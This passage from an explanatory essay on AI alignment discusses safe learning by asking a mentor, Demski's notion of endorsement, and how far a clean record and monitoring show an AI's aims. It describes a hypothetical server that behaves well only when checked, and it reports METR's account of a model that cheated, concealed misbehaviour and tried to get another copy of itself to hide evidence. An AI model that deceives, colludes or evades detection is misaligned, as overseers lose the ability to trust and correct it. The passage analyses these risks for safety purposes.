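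This assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. The agent also has to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. For choices between two actions, it is enough that some learner has a finite mistake bound for the class, as the halving algorithm does for a class of 1,024 functions. The agent can then mostly follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. As the number of rounds grows, both its extra risk over the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

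The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where they never see exactly the same situation twice. The average shortfall from the mentor's reward again approaches zero, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds when n = 1, and 10^22 times as many when n = 10. These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do much better in practice.

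The results also require the mentor to follow a fixed policy, answer whenever the agent asks, and give answers that the agent can carry out. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. An earlier result by Kosoy allows the agent to surpass its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

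A user cannot use a server as its mentor if it cannot understand the server's answers, and even if it can, it still has to trust them before it acts. A human expert could be the mentor instead, but only where the expert knows which actions are safe. Asking for help replaces dangerous experiments with the mentor's knowledge, so it offers little protection in work that only the server can judge.

### Taking another's conclusions as one's own

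A user who can neither check the work nor risk a trial might still accept the server's conclusions because it trusts the server's judgement. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has a formal definition of this, which he calls **endorsement**. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about a claim X if, on learning that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would adopt p as her own:

P_Alice(X | "P_Bob(X) = p") = p.

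Suppose Bob has looked at a tossed coin and Alice has not. If she learns that he is 99% sure it landed heads, she should be 99% sure as well. This requires Bob to be better informed than Alice, but not infallible. He has no reason to adopt her beliefs in return.

The definition extends to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy whatever he chose were she pursuing that goal. She does not have to know his reasons, so a chess player can endorse an engine's move without understanding it. But the goal may not be Alice's own. For example, she can endorse her opponent's moves as excellent ways to beat her. Before she lets Bob decide for her, she has to endorse him as pursuing what *she* wants and believe that he reports his conclusions honestly, since the formula refers to what he believes and she may know only what he says.

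Past successes help to rule out an incompetent server, but they may be no evidence of its aims. Suppose the user is considering two kinds of server. One always does its best for the user. The other does so only when the user can check the work, and otherwise serves its own ends. Both would produce a perfect record on checked work, so 1,000 successes would not change the odds between them. If the second kind failed on average once in every 1,000 checked jobs, 1,000 successes would favour the first kind, but only by a factor of about 2.7.

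Checking jobs at random helps if the server cannot predict which ones the user will check. But random checks cannot cover kinds of work that the user is unable to judge, and a capable server may recognise which kinds those are. Handing more of the work to successive generations of AI agents makes this worse. If each generation's assessment of the next has an independent 95% chance of being right, ten assessments in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time.

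METR reasons similarly about faults in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was fairly overt when it cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had already reported that it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become *more* concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post under an agreement between them, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

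A model's clean record is only as informative as the monitoring behind it, so the user needs separate evidence that the monitoring works. The monitor does not have to be good at the task. Suppose a server guesses coin tosses correctly 99% of the time, and a monitor cannot predict the tosses but raises an alarm whenever the server is wrong. A user who reverses the server's guess at every alarm will always be right.

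Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure how well such monitoring works for research. One team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the experiment would show what share the second team misses. That share would apply to a real server only if the server's errors were about as hard to find as the planted ones.
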